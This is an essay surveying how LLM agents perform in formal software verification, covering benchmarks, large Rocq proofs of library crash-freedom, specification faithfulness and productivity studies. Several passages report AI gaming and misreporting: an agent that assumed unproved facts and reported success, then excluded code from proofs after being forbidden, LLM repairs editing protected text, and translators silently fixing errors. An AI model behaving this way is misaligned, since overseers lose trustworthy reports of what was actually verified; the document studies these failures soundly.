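Opus 4.5 looks far weaker on *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects about compilers, programming languages and other formal-methods work. It proved 31 per cent of them. Gemini 3 Pro did best with 41 per cent, and GPT-5.2 proved 13 per cent.

These theorems depend heavily on definitions that exist only in their own project. One theorem, from a course on proving compilers correct, involves two definitions of what it means to run a program in a small language. The first goes straight from the starting memory to the final memory, and the second proceeds a step at a time. The task is to prove that the second definition allows whatever the first allows. A model has to understand both definitions and the ones they are built on, and it can't have learned them from Lean's mathematics library.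 Xin and colleagues found that models succeeded less often as these chains of definitions and lemmas grew.

Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model trained for mathematical proofs, solved fewer than 6 per cent of the tasks, so its skill at competition problems in Lean transferred badly to software.

Finding the right definitions and lemmas was only part of the difficulty. The scores above come from a version of the test in which the researchers gave the models the definitions and lemmas that the human proof used. When the models had to search the whole project instead, Gemini's score fell from 41 to 35 per cent and Opus's from 31 to 23. But even with the definitions and lemmas supplied, the best model failed on 59 per cent of the theorems.

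The gap between 31 and 94 per cent does not measure how much harder these theorems are, because the two benchmarks use different languages, Verus's solver does much of the proving, and the models had different amounts of freedom. Xin and colleagues allowed eight attempts at each proof, with up to three rounds of repair. In the other study, Opus 4.5 had no time limit and took 15 minutes on average. On a separate set of 100 VeriSoftBench tasks, models could also see the lemmas earlier in the same file. Gemini proved 65 per cent of those tasks, and Aristotle, a commercial prover from Harmonic, proved 69 per cent.

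The published results on seL4's theorems are hard to compare for similar reasons. The three reported success rates are 27, 51.67 and 77.6 per cent. The lowest comes from earlier work with its own setup. The middle one is for a small model that can run on a local machine, which proved 341 of 660 theorems that researchers took from parts of the proof marked as important. The highest is for a system that combines an LLM with systematic search and Isabelle's automatic tools, and it was tested on a different set of seL4 theorems. LLMs have probably got better at these proofs, but we can't tell how quickly from these three figures.

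All of these benchmark results come from models that were several generations old by autumn 2026, when researchers were using newer models on whole programs.

### Turning a test into a theorem

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described proofs that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had produced about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Nobody had written specifications for these libraries, so the team used the libraries' fuzz tests instead.

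A fuzzer runs a program on enormous numbers of semi-random inputs and waits for a crash. To point one at a library, a developer writes a harness, a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library, perhaps by asking the library to read the bytes as an image. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such harnesses around the clock for over a thousand open-source projects. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the pipeline turns a harness into a theorem:

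1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one self-contained program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions. It also inserts checks that make the program crash whenever it misuses memory, because many such errors would otherwise do their damage silently.
2. Software generates the theorem from the program's machine code, a mathematical description of what each RISC-V instruction does, and another of how Linux runs a program. The theorem states that for every input smaller than 64 MB the program ends normally, however the operating system responds and wherever it places the program's data in memory.
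3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, the theorem is false. The agent then repairs the library, the software generates a new theorem about the repaired version, and the agent proves that one.

The proof covers every possible input under 64 MB, while a fuzzer might try only billions of them. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

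The fourth step gives the agent a chance to cheat, because a library that does nothing never crashes. The team therefore penalised repairs, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and logged and audited every change.

The pipeline produced proofs for 239 harnesses. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on a Russian open-source news site, they total about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needs around 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction.

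The agent also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files. Some bugs appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try.

This is a big change from the experiment at Galois a year earlier, in which an expert had to manage Claude Code throughout. For this one property, much of what Kleppmann expected happened less than eleven months after his forecast. However, the figure of 123 libraries counts only successes, so it doesn't show how often the method succeeds. Generating the proofs also takes a great many tokens, and Lim and colleagues put reducing token use first among the improvements the method needs.

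### What the proofs cover

Crash-freedom is unusually easy to specify. It means the same thing for an image decoder as for an XML parser, so a single statement can cover all 123 libraries. It is also a weak requirement, though some harnesses check for more. For example, a harness might compress the input, decompress the result and deliberately crash if the output differs from the original. A proof that this harness never crashes also shows that the library returns the original data.

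However, a harness uses the library in only one way, and the proof covers only that use. Lim and colleagues invented a small library to show what can go wrong. A program using it opens a stream of 64 bytes, then reads 40 bytes twice. The second read should stop after the 24 bytes that remain. But the library compares the request with the length of the whole stream, so it copies 40 bytes, including 16 from past the end of the stream. The harness reads only once, so its theorem is true but doesn't reveal the bug.

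They propose harnesses that treat the input as a list of instructions and can make any sequence of calls the library's rules allow. A proof about such a harness would cover every program that uses the library properly, but it would be harder to find, because the prover has to reason about sequences of any length and about data that persists between calls. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge for AI provers.

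The team proved two much stronger properties. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows the published standard for that format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof in Verus that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. Python's official definition is not mathematical, so that description had to be checked against standard Python. On more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, the new interpreter and standard Python agreed 99.95 per cent of the time. The 850 or so disagreements were known edge cases.

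Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved. Keles likes the decision to work from machine code, because nobody then has to trust the compiler, which may have bugs. But the descriptions of the processor and of Linux can also be wrong, and both need separate checking.

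### Harder machines

The library proofs cover sequential RISC-V programs. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, as the team acknowledged, and load them in a way that the proofs don't model.

Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic published a proof about a program for x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) illustrates why this is harder than on RISC-V. Before a C program's own code runs, the standard library runs setup code. On x86 with glibc, the usual library on Linux, this setup uses about ten times as many distinct instructions as on RISC-V with the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used. The simpler library's function for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions, including 4 jumps. The glibc version selected on Zellic's test machine has 316 instructions, including 45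 jumps.

Zellic and its partner V12 started in mid-September and published on 30 October. Their proof covers a small program from launch to exit. It assumes one particular model of processor and allows the program to crash during start-up, as long as it does nothing forbidden first. Experts guided the models, and the project has so far dealt with individual programs rather than hundreds. Even so, six weeks is a short time to build a mathematical model of such a complicated processor and prove something useful with it.

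Proofs about operating systems, unlike the library proofs, must account for several things happening at once. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching, down to its machine code. The development contains 1,597,440 lines of Rocq, about a fifth of them generated by tools, and is eight times as long as the 2009 proof of seL4.

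To know what the main theorem means, a reader has to trust 795 definitions spanning 6,660 lines, as well as the model of the processor and some outside libraries. Those lines are 0.4 per cent of the development. But xv6 is only a few thousand lines of C, so understanding exactly what the agents proved may take as long as reading the program.

### Has the hard part shrunk?

In late 2025 the models' main weakness was finding invariants and lemmas for large systems. That weakness has shrunk a lot. A year later agents were producing proofs of hundreds of thousands of lines for one program after another, and they must have found most of the invariants and lemmas themselves. This evidence is indirect, because proofs of crash-freedom need different invariants from proofs about the Kubernetes controller. Yang and colleagues have set aside their 95 hardest tasks, of which the best model proved about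 24. If the newest models still fail on most of the rest, that would be the clearest sign yet of a plateau.

Removing the lemmas and moving to the hardest project raised the cost of a finished proof about sixteenfold for the same model, which might be an obstacle for a developer with a limited budget but not for a well-funded laboratory. The Sonnet results suggest that the cost can hold steady or fall while success rates rise, but they cover only two models.

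Deciding what to prove has also become a larger part of the difficulty. In most of the largest successes, the specification could be copied from something that already existed, such as the libraries' fuzz tests. In an earlier project, Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI translated 1,276 statements from a Rocq textbook into Lean. Software generated all the specifications, since a translation is correct if it means the same as the original. Theorem estimates that the work would have taken about 2.75 person-years by hand.

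A contest to verify Rust's standard library ran into the same difficulty. Volunteers wrote contracts (specifications for single functions) by hand. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that the number of contracts stopped growing around October 2025, when they covered only a small fraction of the library. Amazon engineers then built a tool that finds every eligible function and automatically generates a harness for it, so that functions could be checked without writing a contract for each one. This increased coverage roughly tenfold. The Rust Foundation does not attribute this increase to LLMs.

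Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also think that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the answer, but they are enthusiastic about what AI has changed. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had the model Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's software kits into Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes, some for bugs that depend on the order of events. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding them did not show whether the rest of the code was correct.

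## What stays hard when proofs become cheap?

The best-known attack on program proofs, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), came long before anyone could automate them. It argued that such proofs would never earn the trust that mathematical proofs do. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues hear the proof, referees read it, and others rework and use it, and this scrutiny turns up mistakes. Program proofs are long and dull, so De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expected them to get none of this attention.

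They also thought a fully automatic verifier was out of the question. To mock the idea, they imagined a programmer who feeds in a 300-line program, comes back several hours later and finds a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". They predicted that the message would never appear for any program large enough to be useful.

Automation has dealt with both points. Agents now produce proofs much longer than 20,000 lines about libraries that people use. Nobody has to read these proofs, because the proof assistant's kernel checks every step, so people can spend their time on what the proofs establish. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), which describes extending a proof of a garbage collector (software that reclaims unused memory), reports that the theorem statements and the definitions behind them are far shorter than the proofs.

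The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a letter to the editor that the 1979 paper made excellent observations but drew wrong conclusions. He thought it compared sensible engineering with a view of verification that only the most naive enthusiasts held.

Some of the observations still hold. Requirements start as somebody's informal wishes and a program is formal, so at some point a person has to translate one into the other informally, and no proof covers that step. Specifications of real systems are also enormous and keep changing. For example, the French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and one for going downhill. And a proof that a program matches its specification means little if somebody has adjusted each to fit the other. That problem is worse now because an agent that writes both can put the same misunderstanding into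 both.

A proof checker compares one formal text with another. It can't check whether the formal description matches the program that actually runs, or whether the specification describes what people want.

### Does the description match the program?

Before proving anything about a large system, people usually describe it in a formal language and leave out the details that don't matter. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well LLMs write these descriptions for eleven real systems, including operating system locks and software that keeps several servers in agreement. The LLMs wrote in TLA+, Lamport's formal language, where a description lists a system's variables, their starting values and the actions that can change them. A program called a model checker then explores the states those actions can reach.

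The benchmark scores whether each description follows the grammar of TLA+, whether it runs, whether it matches the real code, and whether it keeps properties the system should have, such as never letting two threads hold the same lock at once. To test whether a description matched the code, the researchers ran the real system, logged its steps and checked whether the description allowed them.

In 2025 the LLMs described a simple lock well but did badly on Etcd, a database that many cloud systems use to store their settings. Only Claude Sonnet 4 got far enough to receive a conformance score. It scored 7.7 per cent (one action out of 13) when it wrote the description directly and 15.4 per cent (two out of 13) when it translated the code statement by statement.

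The team later tested newer LLMs. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* reports near-perfect grammar, but average scores of about 46 per cent for conformance and 41 per cent for the required properties. The team had earlier asked Claude to describe Etcd and got a polished text that passed the grammar check and ran. But the text was the description in the appendix of the paper that introduced Raft, the method on which Etcd is based, and it contained very little about Etcd itself.

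Claude Sonnet's description of ZooKeeper, which helps groups of servers coordinate, had a subtler error. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by voting, and when a server changes its vote, the new vote overwrites the old one. The description kept both votes, as many textbook examples do. Suppose three of five servers vote for A, and one of them then switches to B. In the real system A now has two votes, but in the description A still has three, which is a majority.

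The same description also made the opposite mistake by blocking any message from a later election round than the server's own. The real code moves the server to the later round and then processes the message, which happens in every election. A model checker using this description would report problems that can't occur and miss states that occur all the time.

SIGOPS reports that Specula, an agent built for writing TLA+, has already improved on these scores, with full marks for conformance and for the required properties. The same team made Specula and the benchmark, and the conformance test covers only code that ran while the researchers were logging, so full marks don't guarantee a faithful description. A blog post on the benchmark, also called *SysMoBench* (2026), raises the worry that the test penalises good abstraction, since an LLM that copies the code line by line may conform better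 than one that sensibly leaves out details.

Some programs can be described without an LLM. In the library proofs by Anthropic and Theorem, software generated each theorem from the compiled machine code, so no LLM could describe the wrong program. All 123 libraries share the same descriptions of the processor and of Linux, so those are worth testing very thoroughly. For a single program, this greatly narrows the gap between the description and the real system. It would help less with a group of servers, where somebody also has to describe the network and how it fails.

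### How a false claim becomes provable

Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of informal text or ordinary code into formal statements. A mistranslation can turn a false claim into a true one.

The calculation step "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 45" is correct, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. Changing 45 to 51 makes the step false, and a faithful translation of it should be false too.

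Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, made this change to a step that starts from 3^x = 5 and gave the result to Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. When the step contained the correct 45, Kimina had made x a real number, about 1.46. After the change, it made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, because the powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible, whatever B is. The translated step is therefore true, so a prover can prove it and the mistake passes the check.

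To find out how common this is, the researchers took 12,784 steps from solutions that experts had marked as error-free. They had an LLM add a subtle error to each one, then gave both versions to eight translation systems. A prover tried to prove or refute every translation. If it proved the translation of an altered step, the translation system had almost certainly corrected the error without reporting it.

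The four specialised translators often silently corrected errors. Goedel, which was best at translating correct steps, also did this most often on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think the cause is training that rewards statements a prover can prove. General-purpose LLMs such as Claude Opus 4.7 silently corrected errors much less often. The method can't detect a translation that is true but about something else, so the real rate of unfaithful translation may be higher.

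### Compiling is the easy part

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. They counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for meaning. On a random sample of 59 translations, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 54 times. GPT-5.2 helped to grade its own translations, and it alone graded those by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

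| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 24% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages | 89% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a drafting tool | 87% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96% | 83% |

Lean's error messages greatly helped GPT-5.2, though more with getting statements to compile than with translating them correctly. The number of statements that compiled rose from 54 to 203, but the number of those that failed the test of meaning rose from 9 to 76.

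One of the failures concerns a set of square matrices that contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each. The textbook says that such a set must contain the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. Some matrices have no inverse, and Lean's library defines the inverse of those as zero. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version but does not contain the identity, so GPT-5.2's almost word-for-word translation of the textbook's sentence was false.

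Human reviewers checked all 67 rejected translations in the table's third row and agreed that 54 were wrong. The newest models did much better. Zhang and colleagues had two LLMs review the 54 rejected translations by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, and only four looked like translation errors. Most of the others were correct translations that the judge had misread, or statements that were already faulty in the source. These results slightly overstate how well the new models did, because Opus 5.5 reviewed its own work, nobody reviewed the translations that the judge had accepted, and the textbooks are public. Even so, the errors that were common with GPT-5.2 have become rare on this kind of mathematics.

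### Specifications for programs

A faithful specification of a program must accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. Suppose a program must find the first 20 in the sorted list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. The answer is position 1, counting from zero. A specification that requires only a position holding a 20 also accepts position 3. One that omits the case where the number is missing rejects the correct answer for that case, which is −1. One that omits the fact that the list is sorted may make a correct program impossible to verify, since a fast search depends on that order.

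In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) found all three kinds of fault when they asked LLMs to write Verus specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Competitors there try to break each other's programs with awkward inputs, so the researchers had a large supply of realistic wrong answers. They turned each specification into a program that accepts or rejects answers and ran it on about 230 tests on average.

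With a budget of $2.50 a problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8 per cent of the specifications right, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1 per cent. The errors often had a cause other than failure to understand the problem. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification, it solved 153 in Python.

These scores may overstate the models' ability, because a specification can pass every test and still be wrong for an untested input. *VerusEval* (2026) describes a stricter method that tries to prove a generated specification equivalent to a reference. A proof covers every input, but somebody has to write the reference first.

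Contest problems are at least clearly worded. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 real bug reports from Python projects. One report describes a plotting library that cuts off part of a histogram. The formal specification requires every point to lie inside the plot's bounds and each side of the bounds to touch a point. Without the second requirement, it would allow bounds far wider than the data.

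The team gave the reports to Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of the fixes that passed all the hidden tests were still wrong for some input. When the model received a correct formal specification, the share of bugs it fixed rose from 85 to 95 per cent. When it wrote the specification itself, it did no better than without one, and only 56 per cent of its specifications passed an audit. Those that failed usually specified only part of the behaviour, like the half-specification of the histogram.

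### What got past the prover

The 20- to 40-fold saving in supervision that Philipp reported comes from one comparison, involving an encryption method called FrodoKEM. A junior developer had spent about six weeks, or 240 hours, writing a similar program and proving it free of run-time errors. The agents needed about six hours of supervision, which is a 40-fold saving. Counting the time spent on reviews and on improving the agents' instructions reduces the saving to about 20-fold. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only. The proof also covers a weaker property than seL4's, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much work a proof like seL4's would take.

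The prover verified all 49,280 required facts, but the software still had bugs. Part of the FrodoKEM code packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the method. Published test values for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

In a program for SSH, which provides secure remote login, the agent swapped two inputs to the calculation that produces session keys. The opening handshake worked because it doesn't use those keys, but the first encrypted message to OpenSSH, a widely used program written by other people, came out garbled. Nobody had included the calculation in the specification, so there was nothing about it to prove. OpenSSH's developers had read the standard for themselves, which is the kind of independence De Millo and colleagues said a verification needs.

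The agent also cheated twice, and a person caught it each time. When it couldn't prove some facts, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent began to exclude pieces of code from the proof instead.

### Using models to attack specifications

Models can help with the problem as well as cause it. To build their benchmark, Ma and colleagues had LLMs try to write a wrong program that met each specification. Software also changed the correct program one operator at a time and checked that the proofs then failed. This is a good way to find missing requirements, and it would soon have exposed the weakened specification of the function that returns the larger number.

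Other groups have models check their translations as they write them. *Sage* (2026) describes a system that looks for and corrects faults the compiler can't detect, such as a dropped condition. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports that scoring drafts for faithfulness during translation left 47 per cent fewer that had drifted from the original meaning. When *Specula* (2026) finds a bug in its description of a system, it tries to reproduce the bug in the real code. This catches false alarms but can't reveal bugs that the description leaves out.

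An LLM is not a safe judge of specifications by itself. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to assess 191 of its own specifications that had compiled but failed their tests, and it approved 49. Asking another LLM helps less than it seems to, because different LLMs tend to make the same mistakes. Attacks on a specification work better when the result can be checked against something outside the model, such as a counterexample that runs or a program like OpenSSH.

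### Keeping a proof up to date

De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to think that verifying a changed program would be easier than verifying the original. In practice, reverifying changed programs has taken a lot of work. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) notes that each change to seL4 requires proving new facts and repairing old proofs, and proposes that LLMs do more of this work.

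A proof about a program can break when the code is rewritten, even if the program's behaviour doesn't change. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers rewrote programs this way and found that the proofs depended on details of the old code. Replacing a single name fixed many of the broken proofs.

LLMs are already good at harder repairs. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) gave them twelve broken Isabelle proofs and got 138 valid repairs in 180 runs. Isabelle accepted another six repairs in which the LLM had changed text it was supposed to leave alone. When the LLM could edit only the proof, this never happened, and the success rate hardly fell, from 31 repairs in 36 runs to 29.

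Small unauthorised changes can add up. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes how the definitions and assumptions in a verification of a two-tank control system gradually changed. Isabelle accepted the finished theory, but the theory no longer matched the researchers' original task.

These results make it very likely that maintenance has become cheaper, but they measure the number of repairs, not hours or dollars. An agent that can write a whole proof can also write a new one after every change, so the objection from 1979 is now mostly about price. Each finished proof about the Kubernetes controller without its lemmas cost roughly $230 with Opus 4.5, so ten changes that each needed a new proof would cost about $2,300. That may be acceptable for an encryption library that rarely changes, but not for a web shop that changes every day.

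### Have people decided what they want?

The evidence favours the view that specification is just the work left now that proofs are easy to produce, rather than a point where LLMs get stuck. In the textbook test, the share of faithful translations on a single attempt rose from 20 per cent with GPT-5.2 to 83 per cent with the newest models. The Codeforces problems would be a good check on whether this holds for software, because the best score on them comes from an older model.

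But in all these tests, somebody had already settled the meaning. A textbook theorem, a contest problem and a piece of running code each have fairly definite content, and the model only has to express it. When it fails, the cause is the model's own limitations, and models are improving.

The results on bug reports are less clear. The system that produced the correct specifications for Ma and colleagues could see the accepted fix and the hidden tests, while the model under test saw only the report. Some of the model's bad specifications may be due to a lack of skill, and others to information missing from the report. Giving the same reports to several programmers working separately would help distinguish these causes. If the programmers agree with one another but not with the model, the model is probably wrong, but if they disagree among themselves, the report doesn't contain enough information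 to settle what the specification should be.

People disagree even about whether a mathematical statement has been translated faithfully. When Zhang and colleagues asked three reviewers to judge translations, each pair agreed on between 76 and 91 per cent of them. Of the 227 textbook statements, 18 were false as written or had lost necessary context.

Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications with their standards. Experts would then argue about the meaning of SSH once, and every later program could use the result. The swapped ingredients would have caused a proof to fail. This is a good idea for encryption, file formats and anything else that many programs implement.

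A payroll has no such standard. Suppose a driver on the French railway spends half a shift going uphill and half going downhill, and the rules don't say which rate applies. An agent writing the specification could find this gap in minutes and propose a sensible answer, but the railway and its drivers would still have to agree on it.

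## Does cheaper code mean more finished software?

People have always had to agree on what a payroll program should do, and no programming tool has removed that need. But tools have taken over much of the other work, and since the 1950s their makers have often expected them to take over nearly all of it.

### FORTRAN and COBOL

In the early 1950s, programmers usually wrote every machine instruction by hand. IBM was designing FORTRAN, a language in which a scientist could write something close to an ordinary formula and have a computer translate it into instructions. In a preliminary report on the project, IBM (1954) predicted that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging".

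The report broke down the cost of an average problem. Analysing the problem and planning the program accounted for less than 25% of the total, paying people to code and debug for a little more than 25%, and computer time for debugging and for running the finished program for about 25% each. If FORTRAN eliminated coding and debugging, the cost would fall by slightly more than half. It could not fall much further, because people would still have to analyse the problem and run the program.

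Others also thought that much of programming was clerical. *Advanced Coding Techniques* (1954), a set of MIT course notes, lists eight steps in preparing a program and describes three of them (coding, typing and debugging) as "essentially routine operations" that a computer could in principle take over. The notes were largely right about coding, which then meant turning a finished plan into machine instructions. Software now does nearly all of that, and "coding" now means writing the program in a language such as FORTRAN. The notes were wrong about debugging, because a wrong answer often means that the programmer misunderstood the problem.

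FORTRAN came out in 1957 and was a huge success. HOPL's *FORTRAN*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of programming languages, calls it the most widely used language for numerical calculation, though poor for organising large programs. By 1961 IBM was making a narrower claim, which was true. Its *General Information Manual FORTRAN* (1961) promised to remove most of the difficulties of machine language for mainly mathematical problems.

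COBOL did the same for business from 1960. Its designers hoped that managers would be able to read programs, and an instruction might read "ADD TAX TO PRICE GIVING TOTAL". Anyone can read that line, but only someone who knows the business can say whether the tax applies before or after a discount. Managers did not take over the programming, but Roger Clarke, a consultant, writes that languages of this generation made programmers much more productive and required less skill. Programmers wrote about as many lines a day as before, and each line did more.

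### Application development without programmers

Martin (1982) made the next promise in *Application development without programmers*, writing that "a new wave is crashing in" after twenty years of little change. The wave was nonprocedural languages, in which a person describes the result and the software works out the steps. For example, someone might ask for every customer who owes more than £100, largest debts first, without explaining how to search or sort. Martin expected many programmers to resist.

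These languages did let people get reports out of databases without waiting for a programmer, and they are still useful for that. The request about debts works because somebody has already decided what counts as a customer and a debt, and arranged the records to match. Most of a programmer's work on a new system goes into decisions like these.

Program generators had a similar fate. The Last One, an optimistically named British product of 1981, asked its user a series of questions and wrote a BASIC program from the answers. Generators worked well for parts that are much the same in every business, such as a form for entering addresses. They were less useful for the rules that differed between businesses, and firms kept hiring programmers.

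### No silver bullet

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave the best-known explanation for this pattern in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. He predicted that no single development would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. When he reviewed the forecast in 1995, nothing had proved him wrong.

Brooks divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulty is working out what the data mean, which rules apply and how hundreds of parts fit together. Accidental difficulties, meaning those incidental to the work, come from the tools, such as having to write machine instructions or wait hours for a result. Brooks credited languages like FORTRAN with at least a fivefold gain in productivity because they removed so many accidental difficulties, which left fewer for later tools to remove.

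He also considered program verification but did not expect it to make programmers much more productive, because he thought the hardest part of the job was arriving at a complete and consistent specification.

The arithmetic behind his forecast is simple. Suppose a job takes one unit of time and a tool makes a share p of it s times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − p, and the faster part takes p/s, so the whole job speeds up by

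1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer designers know this as Amdahl's law.

| Speed-up of the affected part (s) | Whole job if p = 0.5 | Whole job if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 times | 1.82 times |
| 10 times | 1.82 times | 5.26 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 9.17 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 10 times |

IBM's budget for FORTRAN is close to the middle column. The original seL4 project is close to the right-hand one, since the proof took about 20 of roughly 22 person-years. If the proof had gone ten times as fast, the project would have needed about four person-years. Dubach (2026), a blogger, estimates that writing code is only 25 to 35 per cent of the work of developing software, so a tool that wrote all the code instantly would speed up development by a third to a half. Faster proofs therefore help a project that was going to be verified anyway far more than faster coding helps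 an ordinary project.

The usual objection to applying Brooks's argument to LLMs is that they also help with the work he called essential. Unlike a FORTRAN compiler, an LLM can flag an ambiguous pay rule, suggest a design or draft a specification. If coding is half the job and goes ten times as fast, while the other half goes twice as fast, the whole job goes 3.3 times as fast, compared with 1.8 times if only coding speeds up. But if only coding speeds up and reviewing the machine's code adds 20 per cent of the job's original time, the overall speed-up falls to 1.3 times.

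The objection is a good one. Brooks had reason to say that better ways of writing down ideas could not supply the ideas, but LLMs do more than write ideas down. The limit may still exist, because some of the remaining work is people making up their minds. We would need to measure how much faster the whole job now goes.

### Are individual programmers faster?

The first large experiments tested autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those with the tool completed 26 per cent more tasks, though the margin of error was wide.

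In a 2025 trial, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

That result describes the tools of early 2025, and METR had trouble updating it. Its second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took 18 per cent less time for developers who had been in the first trial and 4 per cent less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero.

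METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for this reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Leaving out the tasks with the largest time savings makes the average saving look too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. It thinks AI was saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say how much.

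Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions, which were off by about 40 percentage points in the first trial. In the survey described by METR (2026), 349 technical workers gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates for the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times.

Both kinds of answer could be honest. Suppose a researcher runs the usual experiment and also has AI build a dashboard that would have taken two days by hand. The researcher has done three days' work in one, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. METR checked the most enthusiastic answers, which came from seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

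Estimates based on finished work can also overstate the time AI saves. Epoch AI had LLMs estimate how long each change by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 per cent of the contributors' working days produced changes estimated to need more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or something else.

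### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Little changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and kept rising with use.

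The gain doesn't seem to come from people splitting their work into smaller pieces, although a target like this gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than the total. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain.

It is less certain how much of the doubling came from AI. Comparing AI users with colleagues in the same month gives a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time in early 2026. AI's effect was about 1.5 times if it caused none of that shared rise and 2.09 times if it caused all of it. The company was also an unusually good place to use AI, with no limit on spending and a lot of recent code. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in code projects started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain that could have been chance. METR's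 first trial also involved mature projects, which may partly explain why its result was so different.

Human review did not keep up with the increase in code. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

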